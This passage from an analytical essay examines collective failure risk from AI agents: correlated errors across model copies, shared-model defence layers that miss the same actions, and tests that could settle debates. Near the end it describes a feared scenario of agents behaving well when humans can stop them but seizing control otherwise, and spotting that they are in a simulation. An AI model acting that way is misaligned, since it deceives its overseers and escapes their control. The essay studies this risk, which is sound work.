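Engineers can count threads or queries and compare the count with a limit. Nobody has a comparable measure for a whole country, though parts of one could be tested. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI for a day and see how many patients the staff can treat. The feedback loops in outages were also less obvious than they look in hindsight. Facebook's engineers spent two years on link imbalance before they found the loop behind it.

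A more serious difference is that a society cannot be restarted. Facebook turned off its whole site in 2010 and let people back slowly, which no government can do with an economy. On the other hand, a server in a retry storm keeps sending the same request, while people can telephone, use paper, buy from somebody else or stop using a system they no longer trust. This probably ends most failures early. But in a panic people may all do the same harmful thing, and they can abandon a system only if they have an alternative. The insurer's 500 remaining clerks could not handle 20,000 claims a day, however well they adapted.

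A company that runs a model centrally can also withdraw it or restore the previous version for all its customers, which is probably the closest society will get to a rollback. But if the customers all depend on the model so heavily that they cannot survive an interruption, withdrawing it could trigger a collective failure, even if the shutdown is justified.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, whose training data also overlap. If 1,000 agents each make a serious error on 1% of days and their errors are independent, about ten agents fail on a typical day. If they all fail under the same conditions, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

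A 30-day trial of ten agents would have a 95% chance of including an error in the first case, but only a 26% chance of including a bad day in the second. Testing all 1,000 agents for a month would not make a bad day more likely to appear, because they would all experience the same days. The trial would have to last about 300 days to have a 95% chance of including one. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since they receive different instructions and tasks.

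In this unusual case, a small test is as good as a large one. Testing one copy under 300 different conditions reveals as much about the shared error as testing 1,000 copies under them, and it could take just an afternoon if the developers could list the conditions. But they may not think of the one that triggers the error, particularly if that condition arises only after other systems have begun to fail.

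Correlated errors also weaken backup protection. OpenAI relies on layers of defence, all of which would have to fail before an accident. If two layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, one action in 10,000 gets past both. If both layers use the same model and miss the same actions, one in 100 does. Dung and Mai (2025) argue more generally that layered defence works only to the extent that the layers fail under different conditions.

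### Observations that would favour each side

Hospitals or banks could test directly for dependence by switching off their AI once a year. If they could do less without it each time, while their ordinary service stayed excellent, that would support the idea of a growing vulnerable state. Researchers could also run trials with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 agents. If harm per agent rose with the number of agents while each agent behaved the same in isolation, the results would support Hammond and colleagues.

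Neither result would show that the failure could last. The evidence for that would be a real incident that continued after the provider had restored a working model and the original shock had passed. Christiano's more specific fear would gain support if agents behaved well in simulations where people could still stop them, but seized control in otherwise identical simulations where people could not. If the agents never seized control, that would be only weak evidence against the fear, because a capable agent might recognise that it was in a simulation.

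The best evidence for OpenAI's position would be a record of collective failures that first appeared in a mild form and that somebody recognised and fixed before the next release. The message board of June 2026 only partly fits, because the sign came early but the staff missed its importance. It would also help if companies published forecasts of group behaviour based on small trials and these proved accurate at full scale. The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be that critical services continue to adopt AI slowly, buy it from several suppliers with different weaknesses, and resume work within hours when one supplier fails.

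A few years without a failure would be weak evidence that a collective failure can't happen, because on an ordinary day the insurer pays its claims on time whether two of its offices depend on the AI or all 100 do.
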